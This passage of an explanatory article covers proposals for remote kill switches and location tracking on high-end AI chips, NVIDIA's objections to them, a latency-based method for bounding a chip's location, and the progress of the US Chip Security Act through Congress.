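Even a safe key gives its holder a lot of power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government could use control over chips to restrict legitimate work, and that the agency in charge would attract attackers. They propose limiting such mechanisms to high-end data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Most people's computers would then be unaffected, but a shutdown could still affect people who depend on services that run in those data centres. Ansari adds that large AI companies might use the rules to keep out competitors. States that import chips would also be giving chip-producing countries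 the power to shut them down remotely, which the IAEA cannot do to nuclear plants.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA published its objections in August 2025, days after the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned it on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American experts' claims that the technology to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such feature.

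The episode shows that a suspected kill switch can cost a chipmaker sales even if it does not exist. It also gives foreign buyers a reason to prefer chips made in their own country, which the United States would not be able to switch off.

NVIDIA objects to a kill switch because attackers could use it against hospitals and vehicles, and because it is a permanent flaw that the user cannot control. When researchers discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies worked to remove them, and NVIDIA considers it perverse to add a new weakness on purpose. It also rejects the comparison with phones that owners can lock or erase remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

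NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government had access to keys that could decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in the design, many people objected to the surveillance, and the chip was never widely used.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper chip let the government listen to private calls, whereas an off-switch need not reveal anything about what a chip is computing. But both depend on a central store of secrets that is very valuable to a thief. O'Gara and colleagues discuss the same case and conclude that a new scheme without strong safeguards against government abuse would probably fail as the Clipper chip did.

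Supporters of such mechanisms reply that a published design that outsiders can inspect is not a secret backdoor. Limiting the mechanisms to data-centre chips would exempt chips in cars and medical scanners, they argue, although hospitals and other critical services also use data centres. They add that hardware locks are commercially possible, since Intel already sells processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Chipmakers might also benefit, because governments might allow more exports if they could verify how chips were used.

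None of these replies addresses the danger of a stolen key. The obvious answer is to share the key among several holders, but Ansari rates joint control as the idea furthest from working. NVIDIA's alternative is software that customers install by choice. It cannot stop an unwilling customer, so it avoids the danger but is useless as an off-switch against the operator.

### Tracking a chip without disabling it

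American law is moving towards tracking, which is technically easier. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

**greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

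If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the location less certain, but cannot speed it up beyond this limit. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in another device in Singapore and move the chip anywhere.

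Internet connections take indirect routes, which slows responses and makes the estimates rougher. Using many servers helps, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track their chips' location and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard. A more flexible version from June 2026 was offered as an addition to the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Within a year of becoming law, it would require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The mechanism could be a location check like the one above, a regular audit at the customer's site, or a statement from a trusted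 American company that all the chips are accounted for.

The June text also states that nothing in it directs the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the government to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It applies only to chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a data centre in the United States. These clauses limit what the act requires, but they do not forbid kill switches in general, and another clause preserves the government's other export powers.

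If a check failed, the owner would have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or verify the chip before a report to the Commerce Department could be required. A false alarm would therefore lead to paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but the chip would keep running.

Even this milder approach has critics. The chip industry's trade association has said that mandatory tracking could be costly, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could give attackers a way in. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presents better detection of smuggling as a benefit to exporters because it could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries.

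A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By mid-November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. Eastland reports that the early December agreement to attach the act to the final defence bill involved minimal changes, but Congress had neither released the final text nor passed the defence bill, so the clause about kill switches could still change. Some version of the act is likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

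NVIDIA's November requirement that some foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence is a similar step. The Commerce Department will use the tool's results in audits, and NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Location tracking could be extended to disable chips. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove where it is. The location check would act as an expiring licence. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not require this, so a smuggled chip that failed its location check would keep computing until someone found it and switched it off.
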